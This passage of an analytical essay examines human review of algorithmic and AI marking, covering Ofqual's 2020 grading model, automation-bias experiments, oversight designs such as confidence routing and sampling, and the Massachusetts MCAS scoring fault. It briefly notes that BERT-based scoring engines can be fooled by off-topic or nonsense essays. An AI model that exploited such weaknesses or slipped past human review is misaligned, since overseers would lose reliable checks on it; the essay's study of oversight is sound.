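Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it, but one grade matters a great deal to an applicant whose university offer depends on it. Ofqual had also tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject. In 51 of 55 subjects, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of students. But Ofqual assumed in this test that schools' rankings would be correct. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, who make mistakes, so the model was probably less accurate in practice.

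Nobody can say how many of the 281,000 cuts were wrong, because the exams never took place. The teachers' grades were so high overall that many of the cuts were probably right.

### The best student at a weak school

Suppose nobody at a school has got an A* in chemistry in the past three years. This year's class of 30 is much like earlier ones, except for one brilliant girl. Her teacher ranks her first and predicts an A*, and her GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally.

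In the national table from Ofqual's worked example, 36.1% of students in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth, where a typical classmate might be. Replacing one typical classmate with this girl therefore raises the expected number of A*s in the class by about 0.36, which rounds down to zero. She gets an A unless the final national adjustment lowers the A* boundary far enough to include her.

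Neither her teacher's opinion nor her own record could fix this. The opinion put her first in the queue for an A* that the school had not been allotted, and the record counted only as one-thirtieth of the description of her class. In a normal year she would have had the exam itself, a new task marked by someone with no reason to care how her school usually did. (Florida's screening test gave overlooked seven-year-olds much the same chance.)

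An improving school had a similar problem. Ofqual decided not to project trends forward because few schools have a steady one. Only 0.8% improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. The decision was reasonable for schools in general but hard on students at the few that were improving steadily. Meanwhile, a mediocre student at a school with excellent past results could get a higher grade than she would have earned in an exam, and she had no reason to complain.

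Ofqual checked for unfairness to groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The Office for Statistics Regulation accepts that gaps between groups did not widen in any of the four UK nations, all of which used a model of this kind. It also thinks that the public's belief that poorer students had lost out was a key cause of the anger. The finding and the belief can both be true, because a model that reproduces last year's gaps passes a test for wider gaps but can still give too low a grade to an able student at a school where few people have done well.

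### The appeal and the reversal

According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, people did little to check individual results before results day, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. It says that the outcry over grades far below the teacher's prediction was foreseeable, and that quality assurance should have included examining such cases. Results lowered by two or more grades made up 3.5% of the total, few enough that exam boards could have asked the schools about them before releasing the results.

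The grounds for appeal were narrow. A student could not contest her teacher's grade or ranking just because she disagreed with it. Her school could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data, or if the school could show that its past results were a poor guide to that year's students. Students who suspected discrimination had a separate route, but MPs on the Education Committee said it was not accessible to all students (The Sunday Post, *Students risk missing out on deserved exam results this summer, MPs warn*, 2020). A dissatisfied student could also sit the exam in the autumn, but universities were filling their places in August.

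Results came out on 13 August. Students protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Each student instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms. The other three nations also reissued grades based on what schools had submitted.

The regulator and ministers could throw out the model's results for the whole country, but a chemistry teacher could not correct one grade. Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee, records on his website that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, confirmed that Ofqual had the final say on how the algorithm was developed. Taylor told the committee that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. He was probably right about any algorithm restricted to the same data, since nothing in those data could have identified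 the girl in the chemistry class. But it might have been enough for her teacher to show evidence of her work to an examiner who had time to look at it before results day.

The reversal helped students whom the model had graded too low. It also restored every over-generous grade that the model had lowered, and students kept the few grades that it had raised. After the reversal, at least 37.7% of grades were A or above.

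### When teachers' grades stood

The government cancelled exams again in 2021. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", and this time no statistical model adjusted the grades. Teachers based the grades on tests, coursework, mock exams and other work from the parts of the course students had been taught.

The checks on grades were light. Each school had to have its grading policy approved and its grades signed off internally, and exam board staff examined samples of students' work from about one school in five. This kind of check can establish whether a student's work supports the grade, but it can't easily hold thousands of schools to one standard, which had been Ofqual's worry the year before.

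According to Ofqual's figures, about 44% of A-level grades in England were at A or above in 2021, compared with 25.2% in 2019. If the 2021 students would have done as well in ordinary exams as the 2019 students did, more than two in five of these top grades were given to work that would normally have received a B or lower. That is a rough upper estimate of the false positives, because some of the rise may have been deserved. Teachers could consider several pieces of work instead of one afternoon's exam, and students were not tested on topics they had missed, though they had also lost months of normal schooling.

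In 2021, about 70% of grades at independent schools were A or above, compared with about 39% at comprehensives. In 2019, the figures were 43.9% and 19.8%, for a slightly different set of schools. The gap grew from 24 percentage points to about 31, even though the comprehensives' share roughly doubled and the independent schools' share rose by only about 60%. Independent schools may have marked more generously, perhaps under pressure from fee-paying parents. They may also have kept up their teaching better during the lockdowns. The grades alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

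Teachers' authority solved the brilliant girl's problem, because her chemistry teacher could give her an A* whatever the school's record. But an A* was weaker evidence of her talent than it used to be, because about 19% of all A-level grades were now A*s. Exams returned in 2022, and by 2023 the share of top grades was close to its 2019 level again.

### A test that can only help

The Netherlands divides pupils at about age 12 among secondary-school tracks that run from pre-vocational to pre-university. The primary school recommends a track for each pupil, based on the teacher's knowledge of several years' work, and the pupil also takes a national test. Since 2015 the school's recommendation has taken precedence. The school had to reconsider it if the test result indicated a higher track, but a lower result did not change it.

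A school that reconsidered its advice did not have to change it, and in most cases schools left it as it was. In 2024 the government tightened the rule. A school must now raise the advice when the test result is higher, unless it can explain why that would not be in the pupil's interest, so teachers can still overrule the test in some cases.

The brilliant girl would have done better under this rule than under either English arrangement. A teacher who believes in her can advise the top track regardless of how the school's earlier pupils did, and if the teacher underrates her, the test gives her a second chance. The rule does not correct advice that is too high. Whether that imbalance is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

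Pupils can gain from the rule only if their test results exceed their teacher's expectations. The Dutch Inspectorate of Education has found that children of less-educated parents tend to get lower advice than other children with the same test results, so they stand to gain the most if schools apply the rule evenly. When the Netherlands cancelled the test in spring 2020, these children lost their second chance for that year.

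Whether a higher track benefits these pupils is harder to establish. Pupils whose advice a school agrees to raise may differ from those it turns down, for instance in how hard their parents pushed, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. In *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers*, de Ree, Oosterveen and Webbink (2023) avoided this problem by comparing pupils just above and just below the test scores at which a school could revise its advice. These pupils are almost equally able, but a point or two on the test determines whether the school can consider a higher track. Most of the effects of moving to a higher track were positive, but some pupils were worse off. The economists concluded that teachers' placements contained a good deal of noise, even if they were not biased on average.

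## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

A teacher who reviews a system's verdicts will correct some of its mistakes and add some of her own. For yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a pupil has mastered fractions, the review does more good than harm if she corrects more mistakes than she adds.

Let *p* be the share of verdicts that the system gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct verdicts that she changes to wrong ones. After her review:

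final error rate = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong (p = 10%), and the reviewer corrects half of the errors (h = 50%) but wrongly changes 5% of the correct verdicts (f = 5%). She removes 50 errors and adds 45, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. If each verdict takes her five minutes, the school pays for about 83 hours of work to remove five errors. If she wrongly changes more than about 5.6% of the correct verdicts, the school would have fewer errors without her.

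Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the illustration, 50 out of 95 are. This threshold is harder to meet as systems improve. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time and the reviewer still caught half of its errors, she would have to overturn fewer than about one in 200 correct verdicts for review to reduce errors.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. A school might accept giving several students undeserved places in an advanced class if that meant finding one able child the system had missed. The size of an error also matters when the system gives marks out of ten, because a reviewer can bring a wrong mark closer to the right one without fully correcting it.

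### Tutors who overruled a better judge

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that lets us calculate h and f for people doing something close to teaching. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public recruited online read remarks that tutors had made to pupils. They judged whether each remark was effective praise, meaning praise that is specific and credits effort rather than innate ability. They judged some remarks alone and others after seeing GPT-4's verdict. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right exactly 80% of the time.

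| | Tutors | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| AI errors corrected (h) | 34% | 25% |
| Correct AI verdicts spoiled (f) | 21% | 13% |
| Overrides that were right | 29% | 31% |

Both the tutors and the public would have done better by accepting all of the AI's verdicts. The tutors caught more of its errors than the public did because they overruled it more often, in about 23% of cases compared with 16%. Their overrides were no more accurate than the public's.

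Although the tutors rejected a good deal of the AI's correct advice, they also showed automation bias. They correctly judged 48% of the remarks that the AI got wrong when they worked alone, but only 34% when they saw its wrong verdict first.

Some participants saw the AI's reasons as well as its verdict. The reasons mostly made people agree with the AI more often, rather than helping them tell good verdicts from bad ones. With written reasons, tutors corrected only 25% of the AI's errors and changed 16% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, and the time per remark rose from about six seconds to about ten.

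*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking facts with AI help, found that when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning had roughly half the odds of answering correctly that unassisted raters had. In the same cases, raters who got AI help without a verdict showed no statistically significant drop. A display that highlights the relevant sentences and lets the teacher decide the mark may therefore be safer than one that gives a mark and the reasons for it.

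Chen and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that teachers shouldn't overrule marking software. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better than the public. The system they checked was about ten percentage points more accurate than they were. Three experts had decided the right answers, so some of the "spoiled" verdicts may have been reasonable disagreements. An experienced teacher marking essays in her own subject could have a much higher h and a lower f.

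### A wrong mark with the answers in plain sight

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a larger experiment in Greece, in which 1,339 experienced schoolteachers saw a pupil's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10 and judged what mark it deserved. They had a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so finding the fair mark took little more than counting. The 5 was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had.

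A teacher who let the 5 stand would be three points away from the fair mark. In the harsh version, teachers were 1.4 points away on average if the mark came from a colleague and 1.6 points away if it came from the AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, compared with the colleague's label. In the lenient version, teachers were 1.9 points away with the colleague's mark and 1.8 with the AI's, a difference well within the margin of error.

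On average, teachers corrected less of the error when the 5 was too generous than when it was too harsh, whoever had supposedly given it. For schools, this matters at least as much as the effect of the label, which the researchers emphasise. Some teachers may have been reluctant to give any pupil 2 out of 10. That is understandable, but a pupil who got four out of five answers wrong then keeps a mark that hides how much help he needs.

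Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, says teachers defer to a strict machine in particular because people take strictness for competence. The experiment gives this some support, since teachers who thought more highly of the AI's ability tended to adjust its harsh mark less. But the researchers asked about ability after the teachers had chosen a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Teachers also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, which fits the explanation less well.

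The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash's article emphasizes this because a school would probably put these teachers in charge of an AI marking scheme. But the differences between groups were less certain than the effects within them, and the paper advises caution.

A more basic limitation is that every teacher saw a mark. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the AI label but not the effect of seeing a mark at all, and it can't show how many teachers would have chosen 8 from the pupil's answers alone. The same researchers registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which a third of about 1,500 teachers would grade without an AI suggestion. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, gives no results.

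### Anchoring

A reviewer who rejects the system's mark may still be influenced by it. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a person's estimate to move towards a number they have already seen. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 70 might see that the system gave it 50 and settle on 64. The school would record this as an override, even though her mark moved 30% of the way towards the system's.

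To measure anchoring or automation bias, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had each pathologist estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without the AI's figure. It counted a case as automation bias only if the pathologist's independent estimate was right, but the AI's figure and the AI-assisted estimate were both wrong. Schools almost never have records like these, because when a teacher sees the AI's mark first, there is no record of the mark she would have given alone.

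A machine's answer to one question can also affect a teacher's judgement of another. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same middling course paper about online education. The paper came with a report from an invented AI detector, which put its AI content at either 7% or 87%. Half of the reports also highlighted four rather formulaic sentences in red, with a note to review them.

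| Detector's report | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 7% AI | 73 |
| 7% AI, with red highlighting | 72 |
| 87% AI | 61 |
| 87% AI, with red highlighting | 52 |

The highlighting made no significant difference to the score when the detector reported 7%, but lowered it by another nine points when the detector reported 87%. The four sentences were identical in every version, so teachers apparently treated them as evidence only when they were already suspicious.

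Some of the drop may have been deliberate. A teacher who believes that a student didn't write the paper has a reason to give less credit for originality. But the teachers also gave lower ratings to the paper's logical structure, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. The findings are preliminary, as Du and colleagues say, because the study used one paper and two extreme percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used such a detector. Teachers who know how often detectors are wrong might give the number less weight.

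### What review costs in time

Checking a mark properly means reading the work, and reading is most of the labour of marking. If Jen Roberts, the San Diego teacher, spent four minutes checking the software's mark on each essay instead of five minutes marking it herself, she would save only three of her fifteen hours on each assignment. She could save far more by glancing at each essay, but then she would catch very few of the software's mistakes.

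*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which twelve people with marking experience oversaw an AI system that had marked two exercises, with 41 answers to each. They had 20 minutes, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Most of them started to mark every answer from scratch and compare their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and several felt frustrated, bored or useless. One said she had gone back to her old marking habits because of how the answers were laid out.

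Afterwards the groups suggested that the time would be better spent checking answers with no marks or full marks, answers unlike any others, and tests that the student had only just failed. Two groups also designed an interface with only a button to finish the task, instead of an accept-or-reject decision on each test, so that reviewers would not mistake their job for marking.

One workshop participant checked answers that had received full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and found this more rewarding. Reviewers who can choose what to check may well drift towards looking for wrongly failed students, leaving undeserved marks in place. The workshops were meant to find out what reviewers need, so they didn't establish which approach would catch more errors.

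UK colleges and universities ran into the same difficulty with real marking. In 2025 Jisc, the digital agency for British further and higher education, launched a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback, with human oversight required throughout. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* reports that educators found the AI's feedback influenced their judgement without their intending it. It also describes a risk that review would become no more than skimming the work and the feedback before clicking "next".

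Jisc attributes the second problem to more than laziness. The participants were using AI to reduce their workload, so they expected to be able to rely on it to some extent. If they had to study both the student's work and the AI's comments closely, it was hard to see what they gained. Jisc gives no figures for the time that review took or saved. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds*, Tom Moule of Jisc suggests that AI may bring richer and more detailed feedback rather than time savings. That could be a good reason to use it, but if a university has already cut its marking hours because it expected to save time, its reviewers won't have time to review.

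### What other fields had already found

Research outside education gives a mixed picture of human review, and the differences between settings are informative.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate, as it did with Chen and colleagues' tutors.

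For marking, this suggests that human review will help most with work that people judge better than the system does. The best undergraduate essays may be an example, since the chatbots tested at three British universities underrated first-class work.

In one of the more encouraging cases, child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a computer-generated risk score when deciding whether to investigate a reported concern about a child. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these with the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had other evidence, including what the caller had told them.

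In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the companies adopted the test. Managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, but the managers who made the most exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. Managers may care about more than length of employment, but there was little sign that these managers had spotted talent the test had missed.

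Both groups had information that the software lacked. The difference plausibly arose because the child-protection staff often had specific facts that conflicted with a wrong score, whereas the managers may have relied more on general impressions of applicants. If so, a teacher who overrules a system because she has seen the pupil solve similar problems unaided has better grounds than one who does so because he seems bright.

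### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

The scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

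According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and often can't tell which is which. Green concludes that the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that would be unacceptable on its own by promising that a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame.

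The formula shows why the second step is a serious worry. If a bad system gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, and the reviewer from the first illustration corrects half of those errors but overturns 5% of the correct verdicts, the final error rate is 18.5%. Her review helps, but nearly one student in five still gets a wrong verdict, and the school can now say that a teacher has checked every verdict. England's regulators relied on appeals in much the same way in 2020.

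Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't propose removing the human reviewers while keeping the algorithms.

One reply is that the evidence isn't as bleak as Green's first step requires. The Allegheny staff caught errors under real working conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which set out four conditions for an effective overseer, also suggests that when oversight fails, an institution can identify the missing condition and supply it. That is a fair point, but the institution would still need to find out whether the oversight works, as Green asks.

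Another reply is that a human reviewer serves purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it, and respecting the dignity of the person it affects. A student who fails may reasonably want someone who has read her work to explain why, even if that person would never have changed the mark. But these purposes don't justify telling her that the review makes the mark more accurate. A school that wants teachers to explain marks should give them time to talk to students, and judge the accuracy of the marks separately.

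Another reply is that the system is often already in use, and a mediocre reviewer may be better than none. This is true if more than half of her overrides are correct, but schools can't assume that they are, and very few seem to have checked. Green's demand for evidence in advance seems reasonable for marks that affect a student's future, but excessive for comments on a draft.

### What makes a reviewer more useful

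The simplest protection against anchoring is to judge the work before seeing the system's mark. This was one of the more successful approaches in the Jisc pilot. Educators read the work and made notes, then looked at the AI's draft feedback and gave the AI their comments for a second draft. They focused on how effective the work was overall and anything that stood out, and left the AI to go through the marking criteria and write up the details.

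An experiment outside education gives some support for having teachers judge a student's work before they see the AI's assessment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about nutrition, one of which was having them decide first. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only an explanation. People also liked them less, which matters if teachers can choose how to use the software. Judging first saves no reading time, so a school that adopts it mainly gains a second opinion.

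A reviewer also needs information that the system lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information unavailable to the AI, but not, on average, when given the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, even though the two overlapped.

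Teachers could easily make the second mistake. A teacher and a scoring engine may both rate an essay highly because it is fluent and well organised, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, each case should usually go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Schools following this advice would decide in advance which work teachers should mark by themselves.

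Extra information can also change what a mark means. In the Greek experiment, teachers who had reservations about AI marking mostly said that it couldn't take account of individual circumstances. One asked how to grade a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. A marking system wouldn't have that information, which is a powerful reason not to hold her back but has no bearing on how well she did the exercise. If her teacher raises the mark to protect her, a study like this one would count it as an error, and the next teacher to see the mark may not realise that she needs help. The school would do better to let the teacher overrule the decision about repeating the year without changing the mark.

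There is less evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors than its popularity suggests. All the participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment had completed a training module on effective praise, yet most of their overrides were wrong. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation in fields such as aviation and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it. More specific training may work better. Megalokonomou told Monash that teachers need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, and her team is developing a programme for this. Until someone has tested it, schools should not treat a training certificate as evidence that their reviewers catch errors.

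Teachers also rarely find out whether their overrides were right. A school could tell them by giving a sample of the work to a second marker who sees neither the system's mark nor the teacher's. The sample has to include work where the teacher accepted the system's mark, because that is where any errors she missed will be. This feedback would probably help teachers overrule the system more selectively, though the evidence for this in marking is thin.

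A school would need a long time to learn much about any one teacher this way. If 50 of her 95 overrides were right, as in the first illustration, she might be slightly better or slightly worse than chance, and nobody could tell which. Pooling all teachers' results by type of work would give a clearer answer sooner. The school might find, for instance, that its teachers are usually right when they overrule the system on faint handwriting and usually wrong when they raise the mark of a student they know well.

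## How is the power to overrule organised in marking and admissions?

Checking an essay properly takes nearly as long as marking it, so institutions that use AI marking usually have people review only some of the work. Reviewers can't correct marks they don't see, so the rule for choosing what they review matters as much as their skill.

| Design | Who can change a result | Errors that tend to remain |
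|---|---|---|
| A person marks and AI checks | The marker, or a second reader if the marks differ | Mistakes that the marker and the AI share |
| AI marks and people re-mark a sample | The people who re-mark, for work in the sample | Most errors outside the sample |
| Confidence routing | The person who receives the low-confidence cases | Errors the AI makes with high confidence |
| AI drafts and the teacher releases | The teacher | Errors that look plausible to a hurried teacher |
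| Appeal afterwards | A new marker, if somebody asks | Marks that are too high, and low marks that nobody contests |

Institutions often combine these designs. Texas, for example, routes low-confidence answers to people and also allows appeals.

### A second reader when the scores differ

At Virginia Tech, a person and an AI model each score an applicant's essays, and another person reads them if the two scores are too far apart. Williamson includes the same arrangement among the options for exam marking she sets out for Ofqual. An exam board can also use the differences between human and AI scores to find examiners who need more training, and then the AI system doesn't directly change anybody's mark.

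The AI's score can't anchor the first reader as long as she doesn't see it. An institution that used to have two people read everything also nearly halves its reading. But whether the second reader sees the essays that need a second reading depends on what kind of mistakes the AI makes.

Suppose an undergraduate essay deserves 74, a first-class mark, and the AI gives it 62, a typical shortfall for first-class work in the study of three British universities. The university asks for a second reader whenever the lecturer's mark and the AI's differ by ten points or more. If the lecturer recognises the essay's quality and gives it 74, a second reader has to confirm her judgement, but if she misses it and gives 62, the marks agree and no second reader sees the essay. With this AI, the check would rarely catch a lecturer overlooking an outstanding student.

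A university could reduce the problem by having a second person read some of the essays on which the lecturer and the AI agreed. It would also learn how often they agreed but were wrong, which it can't learn from the essays on which they disagreed.

Some designs count the AI's mark towards the result. Williamson mentions averaging the human and AI marks, or combining them with different weights. In the example, the average of 74 and 62 is 68, so the essay drops out of the first class although the lecturer marked it correctly and nobody decided to overrule her. An exam board can instead divide the assessment criteria between the AI and a person. Williamson warns that this could credit the same quality twice. An essay with very clear sentences might earn marks from the AI for its style and again from an examiner who finds the argument easy to follow.

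The second reader matters more in admissions than in exams. Universities don't usually tell applicants how readers scored their essays, so an applicant with a wrong score doesn't know to contest it. She also has no teacher who can compare the essay with the score.

### The Massachusetts essays

In July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test, the MCAS, didn't match their essays, and told the principal and the district's leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, thought one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

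Boston.com reports in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays received wrong scores from an AI system, which scores essays based on examples that people have already scored. The state education department blamed a temporary technical problem. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also rechecked the spread of scores in randomly selected batches.

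The department said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district, so one of these figures is probably wrong or counts something else.

Nobody in Lowell could change a score. The teacher could see that something was wrong, and Crocker-Roberge could offer a second opinion, but the state and its contractor had to make the correction. The correction came fairly quickly because Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results each year and a period to report discrepancies. The state had fixed the problem by early August, and families usually receive the full reports in the autumn.

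One school's report therefore led to new scores for students across the state, including those whose teachers had noticed nothing. Rescoring every affected essay can also lower scores that were too high, which schools have much less reason to report.

Massachusetts had tested automated scoring years earlier. According to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), an engine rescored close to 400,000 responses from the 2018 tests and met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures. This was a reasonable trial of how well an engine scores when it works properly, but it couldn't reveal a temporary fault that occurred in 2025.

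### Why a sample leaves most errors in place

In Massachusetts, people score 10% of the essays after the AI has scored them, and the state looks for discrepancies. In a year with 750,000 essays, people score about 75,000.

If the sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays. Even if the human scorers corrected every one, the other 1,260 or so students would have kept the wrong score. A student with a wrong score had a one-in-ten chance that a person would read her essay, however large the error.

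Re-marking a sample of essays is much better for measuring how often a scoring engine goes wrong than for correcting its errors. If an engine gives the wrong score to 10% of all essays, people who re-mark a random sample of 1,000 can estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. On a test with 750,000 essays, however, they would correct about 100 errors and leave 74,900. The testing agency can use the estimate to decide whether to stop using the engine, but the estimate doesn't directly help a student outside the sample.

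The fault may have gone unnoticed in the Massachusetts sample because only 0.19% of all the essays were wrongly scored. If their scores were three points too low on average, they would have lowered the sample's average score by less than 0.006 points, too little for anyone watching the averages to notice.

The largest individual disagreements would have been easier to spot. Even if only 30 essays in the state had errors as bad as the 0 in Lowell, a random tenth of all essays would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. An essay that gets a 0 from the AI and a 6 from a person should prompt someone to investigate. Perhaps the sample happened to miss the affected batches, or perhaps the people running the check looked only at overall agreement.

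Crocker-Roberge suggested that scoring 10% of essays by hand might not yet be enough for high-stakes results. Raising the share to 20% would double the reading and still leave about four in five errors uncorrected. The state might do better to keep the random sample for measurement and add a small targeted check, such as having a person read every essay that scored 0 but was not blank or very short. This would probably have caught the Lowell essay, though not essays whose scores were off by a point or two.

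An exam board also has to decide what to do when it finds a wrong mark in a sample. Williamson writes that it could re-mark only the affected answers if it can explain the mistake, but otherwise may have to consider having people re-mark all of them. The Massachusetts department could trace the wrong scores to a technical problem. An unexplained wrong mark from a chatbot would be harder to deal with, because nobody would know which other students the same mistake had affected.

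Williamson also worries that re-marking only some answers could be unfair, because people and AI systems apply slightly different criteria in practice. That concern is legitimate when the marks differ by one point, but it is a poor reason to leave an essay at 0 when it deserves a 6.

### Confidence routing

A testing agency can try to select the doubtful cases for human review instead of a random sample. *Confidence routing* sends a person only the cases where the system's confidence score is low. How well this works depends almost entirely on whether the score is lower when the system is wrong.

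Suppose an AI system marks 100,000 answers and reports low confidence on 20,000 of them. It gets 30% of those wrong, but only 5% of the other 80,000. If human markers read only the low-confidence answers, they see 6,000 of the 10,000 errors. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 2,000. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, selecting answers by confidence would work no better than random sampling.

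The e-Assessment Association describes an encouraging example of confidence routing in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. The association is an international membership body for people and companies in digital assessment. In the project it describes, human reviewers checked the answers that an AI system marked with lower confidence, and records were kept so that people could examine every decision. The AI's marks agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses.

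An exam board can't judge from the 91% how well the routing worked. It would also need to know how often the AI was wrong when it was confident, how large the disagreements were, and whether the 91% included the answers that went to people. If the AI disagreed with the checked marks on up to 9% of 50,000 answers, that would be up to 4,500 answers, and it would matter a great deal whether people had reviewed nearly all of them or almost none.

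Williamson notes that the confidence reported by current AI systems doesn't necessarily match their accuracy. She also cites research in which scoring engines based on the language model BERT were more easily fooled than an older type of engine, giving unduly high scores to off-topic essays, essays with shuffled words, and nonsense in complex language. If an engine also reports high confidence in such scores, no person will read those essays.

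For a student with an original idea, confidence routing could be better than any other design in which people read only some of the work. Williamson mentions identifying unusual responses as one use of AI in marking, and a system that reliably sent those to an experienced examiner would put human time where the AI is weakest. But if the system fails to recognise that an essay is unusual and gives it an average mark with high confidence, the routing makes matters worse, because the exam board then has a reason to trust the marks that were not sent to an examiner.

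The people running the system should therefore also re-mark a random sample of the high-confidence answers. A few hundred answers would be enough to detect an error rate of 5%, as in the example. They should also compare groups of students. For instance, a system that was overconfident about essays by students still learning English would send too few of those essays to human markers.

Texas combines confidence routing with appeals, but neither corrects a score that is too high when the engine assigns it high confidence. No person will read the answer unless somebody asks for a rescore, and a rescore can't lower the score.

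### When the teacher releases the mark

Classroom tools usually leave the decision to one teacher. The software drafts a mark and comments, and the teacher changes or approves them. She has more authority than in any of the other designs because she can change every mark before the student sees it.

Software companies and teachers also have to decide what happens if the teacher does nothing. Steven Swanson's grading assistant originally returned grades automatically, so when he was busy, students received the AI's grades before he had reviewed them. After he removed that feature, students had to wait until he had time. He had much the same power over the grades in both versions, since he could always correct one later, but in the older version a student could read and believe a wrong grade before he found the mistake.

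Making students wait also makes feedback less useful, because comments on a draft help most while the student is still working on it. The teachers in the grading pilot preferred the software's comments to its scores, so a school could release the two separately. Students could see comments on drafts immediately, clearly labelled as the software's, but receive marks only after a teacher had read the work.

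Williamson is sceptical about the same design in public exams, because proper review takes time and reviewers may anchor on the AI's mark. She recommends adding a second marker when the reviewer disagrees with the AI. That would be expensive for a school, but it would stop a single reviewer from replacing a good mark with a worse one.

Some evidence suggests that educators delegate much of the marking when they use a general chatbot. *How educators use Claude* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, found that educators handed over most of the task in nearly half of their conversations about grading. These records can't show whether the educators reread the essays afterwards or used the grades unchecked.

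Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, was impressed by a more deliberate arrangement at Reading College, which he described to MPs in January 2026 (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A teacher with a large class of students retaking GCSE English had developed an AI application that helped to mark their work and give them feedback faster. Bauckham thought the feedback was good, and stressed that an experienced teacher had designed and supported the system.

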